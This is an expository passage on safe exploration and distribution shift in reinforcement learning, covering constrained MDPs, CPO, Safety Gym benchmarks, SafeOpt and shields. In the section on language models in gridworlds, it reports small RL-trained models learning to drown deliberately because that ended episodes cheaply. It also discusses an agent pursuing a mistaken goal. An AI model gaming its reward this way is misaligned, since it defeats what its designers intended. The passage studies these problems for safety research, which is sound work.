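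A human override also works only if the person is paying attention. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, treated the collection of driving data on public roads as a form of exploration and looked at two fatal crashes. In Florida in May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck after failing to distinguish its white side from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system but did nothing, and investigators named over-reliance on automation among the causes. In Arizona in March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its operator was distracted by a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did, and investigators blamed an inadequate safety culture. Neither car had chosen an unfamiliar action in order to learn from it, so these crashes are not cases of exploration in the sense Amodei and colleagues used, but they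 show that a person who is able to override a system may fail to do so.

Amodei and colleagues proposed testing agents in a suite of toy environments with traps that would catch a careless agent but follow enough of a pattern for a clever one to predict and avoid them. Helicopter competitions and Mars rover simulations already had this feature to some extent, but an agent could learn to avoid one peculiar kind of disaster and learn nothing about others. The suite would therefore include many different pitfalls, both physical and abstract. The eventual goal was a single agent design that could avoid catastrophe in every environment.

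### What a system owes its users in a new place

An agent may rely on a trained network to check whether a route is clear or an action is recoverable. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that such a network can fail silently on data unlike its training data, so safe exploration depends on handling distribution shift.

Amodei and colleagues assumed plenty of labelled data from the training distribution p₀ and little or none from the deployment distribution p*. They wanted a system to perform well on p* often, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. Suppose a speech system gets 95 percent of words right on clean recordings, with an average confidence of 95 percent, but only 60 percent right on noisy ones. If its average confidence on the noisy recordings also falls to 60 percent, it meets the second requirement though not the first, and a user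 can decide to type instead. The systems that some of the authors had trained stayed highly confident while making such errors.

Amodei's example in both interviews was Google's photo software, which had labelled Black people as gorillas. He attributed this partly to training photos that mostly showed white people. The software should have detected that the picture was unlike those it had learned from, and been very careful about which label to assign. An agent can act on this kind of mistake. In the paper's examples, a cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet washes one with soap, and a grid controller wrongly but confidently perceives that a region is short of power and overloads the grid.

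### Assumptions that data can and cannot check

Amodei and colleagues objected to importance weighting because it relies on the covariate shift assumption, which nobody can test without labels from deployment. When the assumption is false, as it is for the drawings on the architect's floor, the method gives a wrong answer without warning.

Other assumptions can be checked against unlabelled data. Suppose a camera reports a dark patch in 80 percent of the places where there is a spill and in 10 percent of the places where the floor is clean. An engineer might assume that in a new office these two rates stay fixed and only the proportion of spills, q, changes. The camera should then report dark patches at a rate of 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q), which always lies between 10 and 80 percent. A rate of 90 percent would prove the assumption wrong, but a rate within the range is only weak evidence that it is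 right. At a rate of 20 percent, the formula gives q = 1/7, or about 14 percent spills, yet a spotless office with darker floorboards could produce the same rate. Amodei and colleagues therefore called such methods more testable but also more fragile when the model is wrong.

Amodei and colleagues doubted that using a very flexible model removes all of the danger of having a wrong one. Even if the candidates included every possible computer program, a finite amount of data could only support learning among programs up to a certain length, and the program that describes nature might be longer.

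So they looked to econometrics for **partially specified models**, which make assumptions about some aspects of the data and leave the rest open. Their example was a linear relation

y = ⟨w\*, x⟩ + v, with E[v | x] = 0.

Here w\* is a list of unknown weights, ⟨w\*, x⟩ is the weighted sum of the inputs, and v is noise. The noise has to average zero at every x, but it can otherwise have any shape, and it can be larger for some inputs than for others. If a designer uses weights w instead, the expected squared error is

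E[⟨w\* − w, x⟩²] + E[v²],

because the condition on v makes the cross term vanish. No choice of w affects the second part, and the first is zero at w = w\* whatever the distribution of x. Provided the training inputs vary enough to determine w\*, the same weights are therefore best after the inputs shift. For instance, the time a robot needs to mop a spill might be proportional to the spill's area. Data on small spills then give the right rate for large ones, however irregular the individual times are. The designer still has to be right that the relation is a straight line, and Amodei and colleagues left open whether such methods could grow beyond simple problems or cautious predictions.

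A more modest aim is to model only the system's errors. In unsupervised risk estimation, the goal is to estimate a system's error rate from unlabelled data. One way is to compare several detectors whose mistakes are independent. Suppose that three spill detectors are each better than chance, and that each errs equally often on spills and on clean floor. If detector i has error rate eᵢ, write aᵢ = 1 − 2eᵢ. Detectors i and j then agree with probability (1 + aᵢaⱼ)/2. If the engineers see agreement rates of 74, 66 and 62 percent for pairs (1,2), (1,3) and (2,3), the products aᵢaⱼ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then a₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so the engineers can work out without labelling any images that the first detector is wrong 10 percent of the time.

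This could work even after a shift so large that accurate predictions are hopeless, because the method only has to report a high error rate. Its weak point is the independence assumption. If the same reflection on a polished floor fools all three detectors, they agree and the estimated error rate is too low, falling to zero if they always make the same mistakes.

A designer can also **train on many distributions** and hope that a system that works well on all of them will work well on a new one. One of the authors had found that this worked in speech recognition, but it doesn't guarantee good performance under conditions outside the training distributions. Amodei and colleagues therefore wanted designers to test the system on data substantially different from every training set, and still to give it a way to detect inputs it isn't prepared for.

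Amodei and colleagues compared these methods to the contracts that software engineers write between parts of a program. Most machine learning systems have an implicit contract that they will work if deployment matches training exactly, a condition that is hard to check and rarely true. Each of these methods tries to work under a weaker condition.

### After the system notices

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is of little use unless the system can then respond sensibly. It could ask a person, but a speech system that is unsure of a long sentence must first work out which part to ask about, and in an emergency there is no time to ask. It could also switch to a conservative policy. Control engineers had methods for guaranteeing that such a policy can always bring a system back to a safe region, but as far as Amodei and colleagues knew, nobody had connected these methods to such a detector.

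An agent can also act to reduce its own uncertainty. In a noisy room it can move closer to the speaker. If it doesn't know whether a chemical reaction is dangerous, it can try a small one under controlled conditions, and if it struggles with accents, it can practise on accented speech. Amodei and colleagues thought this approach was mostly unexplored, perhaps because the popular test environments were too simple to reward it. An agent that responds to distribution shift by exploring like this has to know which experiments are low-stakes when it has just found that its experience is a poor guide.

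Amodei and colleagues first proposed training a leading speech recognition system on a standard dataset and trying to make its confidence accurate on noisy and accented recordings, without harming its results on the original data. A method would inspire more trust if it could also estimate its own performance on new data in other fields, such as image recognition or judging the sentiment of a text. They also suggested an environment in which an agent has to understand speech as part of a larger task and decide what to do when it may have misheard.

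### Whose mistake counts as an accident?

Amodei wanted the five problems to apply to both weak and powerful systems. He told Wiblin that the photo software was a short-term version of distributional shift. In the long-term version, developers train a general AI in a simulation and then put it into the real world, where it may accidentally break many things. He also expected very powerful systems to have some problems of their own that are not on the list.

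The paper defines an accident from the viewpoint of a designer who stands outside the system and knows what it was meant to do. Raji and Dobbe thought this definition too narrow for current systems because it places the fault in the technical design and leaves out the managers, users and bystanders who were involved in the two crashes. A debate on an online forum in early 2020 instead concerned agents capable enough to have aims of their own.

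Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started the discussion with two posts. The earlier one, *Safe Exploration and Corrigibility*, listed in MIRI's *January 2020 Newsletter* (2020), began from a change in how agents explore. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, a designer can consider the learned policy and the random moves separately. When training also rewards the policy for exploring, one network handles both exploration and the rest of the agent's behavior, so the designer can no longer assume the policy is safe and examine only the random moves.

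According to MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020), the second post, *Exploring Safe Exploration*, clarified the first. Machine learning researchers usually take safe exploration to mean that the agent makes no accidental mistakes, and Hubinger asked from whose point of view a mistake is accidental. From the engineer's point of view, every unintended failure is an accident, so the term covers most of AI safety. From the agent's point of view, an accident is something the agent did not intend or would not endorse afterwards. This second definition makes sense only for an agent with coherent goals, and preventing such accidents just makes the agent better at pursuing whatever goals it has.

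Hubinger proposed a different definition, based on two kinds of exploration. A robot that looks into a room to see whether it needs cleaning is exploring within an episode, and ordinary training encourages this if it increases reward before the episode ends. A robot that makes random moves, giving up reward now to improve its policy for later episodes, is exploring across episodes. The designer has to add this second kind on purpose, and Hubinger described safe exploration research as trying to reduce the losses it causes. OpenAI had recently stated a goal that fits this description in its work on *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments. The goal was for a car to learn to avoid accidents without having any.

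The researcher whose wording had prompted the post replied that the wording described how the field used the term and was not a recommendation. The researcher agreed that the definition makes little sense for powerful systems, because it depends on an engineer outside the whole system, but said it suits a company that wants to train a self-driving car without a single collision, since the engineers know what a collision is and can use that knowledge to guide the training. The researcher also asked for a case that would count as better exploration across episodes but not as preventing an accidental mistake, or the reverse. Hubinger had none and said that "accidental mistake" was too unclear a concept to build an example on.

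A contributor to Safety Gym doubted the division into episodes, because people learn without episode boundaries and future agents probably will too, at which point the two kinds of exploration merge. The same contributor doubted that accidents form a separate category. A robot arm that hits a table has had an accident, but its owner would also like it to avoid movements that wear out its joints. Hubinger accepted that the distinction might have been too sharp, but still distinguished exploration that training rewards from exploration that it does not.

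That difference matters because of a worry in the earlier post. An agent with a goal will explore only as far as this helps it reach that goal, and has no reason to find out whether the goal is the right one. Suppose an agent trained in mazes where a green arrow always marks the end has learned to look for the arrow. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else, exploring will help it find the arrow, but it won't try both the arrow and the end of the maze to see which one its designer meant. Such an agent could explore without mishap by its own standards and become steadily better at the wrong task. The critic answered that an agent uncertain about its objective would have a reason to investigate it. Hubinger agreed in principle but did not see how to build such an agent, or how to check that the attempt had succeeded.

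Another participant suggested dropping the word "accident" and measuring regret, the total reward an agent loses by having to learn instead of acting optimally from the start. If a catastrophe loses more reward than everything else combined, an agent with low regret has to avoid it while still learning what it needs. The proposal depends on how the designer measures regret, since some measures compare each episode only with the best the agent could still do from its present state. By these measures, a robot lying broken at the bottom of the stairs has no further regret, because no policy would earn more from there.

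## 2017 to 2019: test worlds and cost budgets

Amodei and colleagues had asked for a suite of toy environments with traps and noted that nobody had tried the existing risk criteria with deep neural networks. Researchers at DeepMind, Berkeley and OpenAI worked on both within three years.

### Water and lava on a grid

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced nine small worlds covering eight safety problems. Each is a grid of at most ten by ten squares, on which the agent moves one square at a time. The agent typically loses one point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. An episode lasts at most 100 steps.

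Each world gives the agent a reward and scores it on a hidden performance measure, which reflects what the designers wanted. In one world, an agent can push a box into a corner on its way to the goal. This doesn't affect its reward, but its performance score falls by 10 points because the box can't be moved out again. In the worlds for safe exploration and distribution shift, the two measures are identical, so an agent that performs badly also gets less reward. Leike and colleagues suggested that these problems may be less urgent than those with a faulty reward, since an agent gains reward by overcoming them.

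The safe exploration world is an island where a robot that isn't waterproof has to walk to a goal. If it enters the water, it breaks and the episode ends. At every step the agent also receives its distance from the nearest water, and it is supposed to keep that distance above zero even while it is learning. Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times, because neither algorithm had a way to use the distance as a limit.

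In the distribution shift world, the agent has to get past a lake of lava. It trains on one layout and is tested on layouts where the safe crossing is one square further up or down. It could cope by looking where the lava is and reacting, or by learning a path that stays as far from the lava as possible. Rainbow averaged −72.5 on the shifted layouts and A2C averaged −78.5. Stepping into lava loses the agent 50 points, so an agent that stepped in on its second move would have scored −52. Both averages were lower than that because the agents sometimes ran straight at the lava and sometimes bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. Training on many layouts would probably have helped, but Leike and colleagues pointed out that the test layout would then no longer have been unfamiliar.

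### Language models on the same grids

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models the same worlds, drawn as grids of typed characters. The prompt identified the model's character and listed its possible moves and what had happened in the last few steps. It did not mention the goal, the rewards or any danger.

The four models averaged between 43.7 and 46.0 points on the island, where the best possible score is roughly 45. On the shifted lava world, where the best is roughly 40, they averaged −54.7, −34.9, −34.1 and −6.5. Çağatan and Zhao print two lava episodes in full, a success that scored 40 and a failure that scored −55. If those scores are typical, the best model reached the goal about half the time and the worst almost never did.

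Çağatan and Zhao traced GPT-5-mini's failures to miscounted columns rather than a misunderstanding of what lava was. In the failed episode, the model moved along below the lava, miscalculated its position as directly under the gap, and moved up into a lava square.

These results measure something different from the 2017 ones. A2C and Rainbow failed when the layout they had trained on changed, whereas the language models had never trained on that layout, so their low scores reflect trouble reading a grid. The island did not test the language models' exploration either, because they did not have to learn anything there. They presumably recognised the water from the map, using general knowledge that the networks of 2016 lacked. Much stronger models than these four existed by late 2026, so the lava scores may already be out of date.

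Çağatan and Zhao also used reinforcement learning to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Scores on the lava world rose steadily at every size, but on the island, the models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water. They seem to have treated it as the goal, since both end the episode. An agent that drowns on its third step loses three points, while one that wanders until the 50-step limit loses 50, so training favoured drowning. The largest model learned to reach the goal in one run, but the result did not hold across runs. The designers could have penalised entering the water more heavily, but they would have had to guess how much more. The alternative is to count the harm separately and set a limit on it.

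### A reward and a budget

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function c(s, a) and a budget d to the usual states, actions and rewards. The agent's problem is to

maximise J_r(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d,

where π is the policy and the expectation covers everything that chance may bring. There can be several costs, each with its own budget. Some researchers leave out the discount γ and add up the cost over an episode of fixed length.

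Suppose the office robot can clean in two ways. Fast cleaning earns 100 points per episode and bumps into furniture 60 times on average. Slow cleaning earns 40 points with 10 bumps. If the budget is an average of 25 bumps per episode, fast cleaning exceeds it and slow cleaning leaves most of it unused. The best policy randomly picks fast cleaning in 30 percent of episodes, which averages 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 25 bumps and earns 58 points. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit Eitan Altman's 1999 work with the general result that a finite problem of this kind always has an optimal policy that stays the same over time, though that policy may have to randomise.

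If the designer knows the transition probabilities and there are few enough states, standard software can find the optimal policy by solving a linear program. The unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each state. The problem is linear because total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. A robot with a camera has far too many states for this method.

### Learning the price of a violation

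The Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary ones. It introduces a number λ ≥ 0, called a multiplier, and defines

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

Suppose an opponent picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive, so the opponent can lower L without limit by raising λ. If the policy stays within the budget, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0 (or any λ, if the budget is exactly used up), which leaves L = J_r(π). A policy that maximises L against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

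For finite problems in which the agent may randomise, the answer is the same if the opponent moves first. That makes the problem easier, because once λ is fixed, the term λd is constant and the agent only has to maximise the expected sum of r − λc. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can do that. The multiplier λ is the number of reward points deducted for each unit of cost. For the office robot, the right value is 1.2. Fast cleaning then scores 100 − 1.2 × 60 = 28 and slow cleaning scores 40 − 1.2 × 10 = 28, so the robot has no reason to prefer either.

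Nobody knows the right price in advance, so the algorithm learns it along with the policy. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_c − d), and a small step downhill gives the update

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c − d)),

where α is the step size. If the budget is 25, the latest batch of episodes has an average cost of 40 and α = 0.01, the multiplier rises by 0.01 × 15 = 0.15. If the next batch costs 20, it falls by 0.05.

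This update can also make the policy swing above and below the budget, which is a weakness of the method. When the multiplier is below 1.2, the office robot always cleans fast, so the multiplier rises by 0.35. When it is above 1.2, the robot always cleans slowly, and the multiplier falls by 0.15. The multiplier keeps crossing 1.2, and in the long run the robot spends three updates in ten on fast cleaning. The average over all updates is 25 bumps, which matches the budget, but at any one time the policy is either well over or well under it. Neural networks change more gradually, but they can oscillate in a similar way. One later variant, PPO-PID, adjusts the multiplier as an industrial controller adjusts a valve, responding to the size and trend of the excess as well as its accumulated total.

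*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) showed how hard it can be to choose a fixed penalty by hand. A simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost for leaving a safe zone narrower than the circle. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the robot ran the circle and incurred very high costs, while with a penalty of 5 it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward.

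### Constrained Policy Optimization, step by step

With a learned multiplier, only the final policy can be expected to meet the budget. Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy along the way to meet it too, at least approximately. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), replaces the slowly moving price with a fresh calculation at each update:

1. The agent acts with its current policy and records what happens.
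2. From these records the algorithm estimates the current cost and the directions in which small changes to the network would raise reward and cost.
3. It looks for the change that raises predicted reward most, while keeping predicted cost within the budget and keeping the new policy close to the old one. "Close" means that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently two policies choose their actions, stays below a limit δ.
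4. If no change that small would bring the cost within the budget, the algorithm ignores reward for this update and reduces cost as fast as it can.
5. It tries the proposed change on the recorded data and shrinks it until the estimates satisfy both limits.

The prediction in step 3 has to judge a policy that has never run. Let A_c(s, a) be the cost advantage, meaning how much more cost follows from taking action a in state s than from doing what the old policy would do on average. CPO predicts the new policy's cost as

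J_c(old) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

with actions drawn from the new policy but states drawn from the old one. This is a small case of distribution shift. The new policy will visit somewhat different states, and the prediction ignores that. The limit δ keeps the difference small, and Achiam and colleagues proved that the true cost after an update is at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any state.

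The guarantee can be too loose to rule anything out. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the second term is about 140, but if each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100. Achiam and colleagues also proved that a more cautious update would always keep within the budget, but it would change the policy too little at a time to be practical. In their experiments, they instead added a safety margin: a second network predicted the chance of entering an unsafe state soon, and CPO counted that chance as an additional cost.

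The experiments simulated a simple rolling body, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. CPO kept the cost close to its limit nearly throughout training. A Lagrangian method with the same kind of limited update usually reached the limit eventually, but overshot or undershot it along the way. With this method, the four-legged robot roughly kept to the limit on the circle task until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest environments but could greatly reduce the reward.

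### Safety Gym

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019 so that researchers could compare such methods on the same tasks. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, also proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to formulate safe exploration. Amodei had earlier helped to set out the problem, and Achiam had helped to build CPO.

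A robot in Safety Gym crosses a cluttered floor to reach a target, press a button or push a box. The three robots are a point that turns and rolls, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged machine called Doggo. The obstacles include forbidden zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. Each combination of robot and task has an easy version without hazards, for debugging, and two versions with hazards, which gives 18 environments for testing safety. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. CoinRun had already used randomly generated game levels to test generalisation.

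Each step with an unsafe contact adds a cost of 1. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and the experiments set a budget of 25 per episode, so an agent may make unsafe contact in up to 2.5 percent of steps. Ray and colleagues scored the final policy on its reward and on whether it kept to the budget. They also measured the cost rate, which is the total cost over the whole of training divided by the number of steps. The cost rate includes violations within the budget, on the grounds that equal costs usually mean equal harm. They acknowledged that a run that alternates between reckless and overcautious behaviour can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and that a very long run can have a low cost rate despite many early violations.

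They tested PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms that ignore cost and limit how far each update changes the policy. They also tested a Lagrangian version of each, and CPO. The table gives averages over the 18 environments, scaled so that PPO scores 1 on every measure.

| Algorithm | Reward | Excess over budget | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
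| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods kept costs close to the budget but lost between two thirds and three quarters of the reward. With Doggo they lost nearly all of it, although the unconstrained algorithms easily made Doggo walk. The agents had learned to be safe mainly by making little progress on their tasks.

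CPO exceeded the budget in almost every environment, which contradicted the 2017 results. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors and inferred that the new environments were harder. They had also left out the network that predicted danger, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, since CPO had nearly kept to its limits without it in 2017. The Lagrangian methods, which have no guarantee for any single update, came much closer to the budget.

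Ray and colleagues also answered the objection that somebody still has to write the cost function and may get it wrong. They replied that an agent can learn costs from human judgements, as it can learn rewards, and that a rule such as not hitting people transfers between jobs more easily than a reward does. They rejected Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement of reversibility as a general definition of safety, because it rules out good irreversible actions, such as cooking a meal, along with bad ones. A cost function can penalise breaking the robot without penalising cooking, provided the designer has thought of both.

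### Later benchmarks

*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) kept and extended the tasks, and included a library of safe learning algorithms. *GUARD* (2023), another benchmark, found that CPO and Lagrangian methods struggled to avoid all violations even when the budget was zero.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) moved this kind of benchmark onto graphics processors, making the simulation 25 to 180 times faster than Safety-Gymnasium's peak speed. It compared seven safe learning methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, again with a budget of 25. No method was best throughout. Only PPO-Lagrangian met the budget in every task at the two harder levels, and it again earned little reward. P3O, which raises its penalty when the agent violates the limit, had the highest reward among the safe policies in 8 of the 24 cases but exceeded the budget in 29 percent of the 24.

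A safety constraint doesn't always reduce performance much. In one episode of the easiest navigation task, an unconstrained agent went straight through the hazards and reached 33 targets, while an agent trained with a constraint went around most of them and reached 31. Learning from camera images was much harder than learning from direct sensor readings. In five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, even without the constraint. In the other three, the constrained agents earned less reward than they did with sensor readings and stayed within the cost budget less reliably.

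The extra speed also let Tomilin and colleagues check how reliable such comparisons are. With three training runs per method, the 95 percent confidence interval extended about 40 percent of the average score on either side. With five runs, it extended 22 percent. Ray and colleagues had used three runs per environment, so small differences between methods in any one environment mean little, though their averages over 18 environments are more reliable. Results also depended on a setting unrelated to safety, the limit on how much PPO can change the policy in one update. Changing it raised the reward of three methods on the box-pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of a method that had previously outscored them.

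### What an average budget permits

A budget of 25 on average cost per episode treats an agent that incurs a cost of 25 in every episode the same as one that incurs none in 99 episodes and 2,500 in the hundredth. The difference may not matter much for bumps against furniture, but it does for a robot near a staircase. If a fall ends the episode and counts as one unsafe step, its cost is 1, and the budget would allow a fall in every episode. If the designer assigns a fall a cost of 2,500, the budget still allows one in every hundred episodes. The cost needed to make falls as rare as the owner wants depends on the budget, so setting the two numbers means choosing an acceptable frequency of destroyed robots.

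One response is to put the limit on the bad episodes instead of the average. A chance constraint limits how often the cost may reach a threshold. For example, a rule that at most 0.5 percent of episodes may cost 100 or more would exclude the agent with the rare disaster, but it would accept an agent that has a disaster once in 1,000 episodes, however large the disaster. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for size because it is the average cost over the worst episodes. Over the worst 5 percent, the steady agent has a CVaR of 25. The other agent's worst five episodes in a hundred include one that costs 2,500 and four that cost nothing, so its CVaR is 500. A CVaR limit of 100 would accept the steady agent and exclude the other.

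Both criteria depend on rare events, which the agent may not have experienced. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of disaster in each episode, the probability that it completes 100 episodes without a disaster is more than a third, and its records then contain no disasters from which to estimate the tail. Cantelli's inequality partly avoids this problem by bounding the tail using only the mean and variance. If cost has mean μ and variance σ², the probability that it exceeds μ by t or more is at most σ²/(σ² + t²). With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, a cost of 25 or more has a probability of at most 10 percent, whatever the shape of the distribution. But a variance estimated from the agent's records still leaves out any disaster the agent hasn't experienced. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which is named after the inequality, builds on CPO's update.

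A stricter approach is to set the budget to zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argued that a positive budget makes sense for wear or battery use, but that any collision with a person is unacceptable. Existing algorithms work poorly with a zero budget. Measured cost can't fall below zero, so a Lagrangian multiplier can only rise, and the result depends heavily on its starting value. CPO spends much of its time on updates that ignore reward. In Wagner and colleagues' method, each update aims for only a fixed share of the largest available cost reduction (75 percent in their experiments) and uses the remaining freedom to improve reward.

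They measured the proportion of episodes without violations, for their method and ten others, on hard Safety-Gymnasium tasks. When the point robot had to reach a series of targets, their method completed 68 percent of episodes without violations and earned a positive reward. CPO completed 86 percent without violations, but its reward was negative. On the four hardest tasks, no method completed more than 93 percent of episodes without violations. Raising the budget from zero to 15 did not help much. On the easier tasks, the older methods used the larger budget and became less safe without earning substantially more reward.

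All of these limits apply to the trained policy. Wagner and colleagues assumed that training happens in a simulator or another setting where violations do no harm, and left safe exploration out of their study. Safety Gym does measure harm during training, but its standard is lenient. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps, so an agent that stayed exactly at the budget throughout would still have spent 250,000 steps in violation. The agents in the experiments also began with no knowledge of what was unsafe.

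Changing the criterion cannot fix this for the algorithms in these comparisons. Ray and colleagues pointed out that such methods keep neither past experience nor a model of the environment, so they must continue to have accidents in order to keep avoiding them. The researchers therefore thought that agents with a memory or a model were more promising. Methods that guarantee safety during learning start from some prior knowledge of what is safe.

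## Staying safe at every step of learning, 2015 to 2026

An agent needs very little prior knowledge to avoid accidents if it starts somewhere safe and danger increases only gradually from there. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) built the SafeOpt algorithm on this idea in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. SafeOpt tries a device's settings one at a time and takes a noisy measurement of how well each one works. The true performance of every setting it tries, including the first, must be at least a safety threshold h. This requirement is stricter than a cost budget, which would permit some harm during learning.

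### Growing a safe set

SafeOpt represents the unknown values with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole curves. Before any measurement, the distribution gives weight to every curve that is about as smooth as the designer expects. Each measurement reduces the weight of curves that don't fit it. The updated distribution gives a best estimate and a standard deviation at every setting, and the standard deviation is small near the measurements and large far from them. A kernel function specifies how closely the values at two settings are related, which determines how fast the standard deviation grows with distance from a measurement. With an initial standard deviation of 10 and a common bell-shaped kernel of width 10, one exact measurement leaves a standard deviation of about 1 at a distance of 1, about 8 at a distance of 10 and nearly 10 at a distance of 30.

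The pessimistic estimate ℓ(x) is the best estimate minus a chosen number of standard deviations. A new setting x′ joins the safe set if some setting x already in the set satisfies

ℓ(x) − L·|x − x′| ≥ h,

where L, the Lipschitz constant, is the most that the value can change per unit of distance.

Suppose the office robot has to find out how fast it may drive. It heads for a wall, brakes at a line 56.4 cm away and measures the gap left when it stops, which must never be less than 10 cm. Its braking distance is really 0.016v² cm at a speed of v cm/s, so the fastest safe whole-number speed is 53. The robot starts out knowing only that 20 cm/s is safe and that driving 1 cm/s faster never shortens the gap by more than 2 cm. If its estimates are accurate to within 2 cm, the safe set grows like this:

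| Speed tested (cm/s) | Estimated gap (cm) | Pessimistic estimate (cm) | Fastest speed now in the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 48 | 39 |
| 39 | 32 | 30 | 49 |
| 49 | 18 | 16 | 52 |
| 52 | 13 | 11 | 52 |

Growth stops at 52 until repeated trials reduce the margin of error. Once the margin is down to half a centimetre, the pessimistic estimate at 52 is 12.6 cm, which is enough to add 53. The estimate at 53 is 11 cm, which is too low to add anything further.

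For each trial, SafeOpt considers safe settings that might enlarge the safe set or might be the best, and picks the one whose outcome is most uncertain. Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and the algorithm eventually finds a setting close to the best one it can safely reach. If a better setting lies beyond an unsafe stretch, SafeOpt will never find it.

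The proof relies on L being correct. If the robot's wheels lose their grip above 45 cm/s and it slides an extra 20 cm, the gap shrinks by more than 2 cm in a single step. After the test at 39 cm/s, the method would still treat 49 cm/s as safe, and the robot would hit the wall at that speed.

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on recorded data. In one test, it recommended films and had to avoid any that a user would rate below the average. For one user, its first four suggestions all passed, while an ordinary exploration rule failed on its fourth. The other test used data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal injuries, where a bad choice of electrodes is often painful. SafeOpt covered much of the safe range, while the ordinary rule soon broke the safety limit. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) used the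 method to tune a flying robot's controller, and Berkenkamp (2016) extended it to several safety limits at once.

### Adding a way back

A robot can switch directly from 20 to 39 cm/s, but to get from one room to another it must pass through the places in between. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* therefore added two conditions in its SafeMDP algorithm. Besides having a pessimistic estimate above the threshold, a new state must be reachable from the current safe set and have a route back that uses only safe states. If the robot can roll down a 3 cm ledge but can climb only 2 cm, the floor below the ledge stays off limits unless another safe route leads back up.

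The main experiment again simulated a rover on Mars, on an area of 120 by 70 metres divided into one-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the safety threshold limited it to 25. It had no height map and had to measure heights as it went. SafeMDP explored over 80 percent of the area it could safely reach in 525 rounds. Without the return condition, the rover soon got stuck. With the return condition but no safety threshold, it drove over the rim of a crater and attempted a slope it couldn't climb. A version that kept all the safety conditions but didn't seek out states that would enlarge the safe set stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

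The settings in this experiment were far less cautious than the theorem requires. The theory behind both algorithms sets the width of the confidence interval at √β standard deviations, with

β = 2B + 300γₜ log³(t/δ),

where B bounds how irregular the true function is and γₜ measures how much t measurements could reveal. At the tenth measurement, with δ = 0.05 and γₜ as low as 1, the interval has to extend more than 200 standard deviations each way. An algorithm this cautious would hardly move. The rover used β = 2, or about 1.4 standard deviations, and a normally distributed value falls below such a limit about 8 percent of the time. Its clean record is evidence about that terrain and those settings, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

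### Filters that change one action

A safe set built this way grows slowly, and it requires a lot of computation when the state has many dimensions. Another approach keeps the learning algorithm unchanged and puts a filter between the policy and the motors.

Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) built such a filter, called a shield, from a rule written in formal logic and a simplified model of the parts of the environment relevant to that rule. Before learning begins, a program treats the problem as a game against the environment and finds the states from which the agent can keep following the rule no matter what the environment does. The shield then blocks or replaces any action that could take the agent out of those states.

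Suppose the rule is that the office robot must never run out of power away from its charger, and each move uses one unit of charge. The robot is six squares from the charger with seven units left. Moving one square further away would leave it seven squares from the charger with six units, so the shield blocks the move. A check that looked only one step ahead would allow it, since the robot would still have charge left. The shield works from the first step of training, but only if its model is right. If the model assumes each move uses one unit but moves on carpet use two, the robot can obey the shield and still run out of power away from its charger.

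Dalal and colleagues (2018) replaced the hand-written model with a learned one. Their safety layer uses a neural network, trained on recorded steps, to predict how a safety measurement c will respond to an action a. The prediction is c + g·a, where g depends on the state. If this exceeds the limit C, the layer substitutes the nearest action that meets the limit:

a* = a − [(c + g·a − C) / (g·g)] g.

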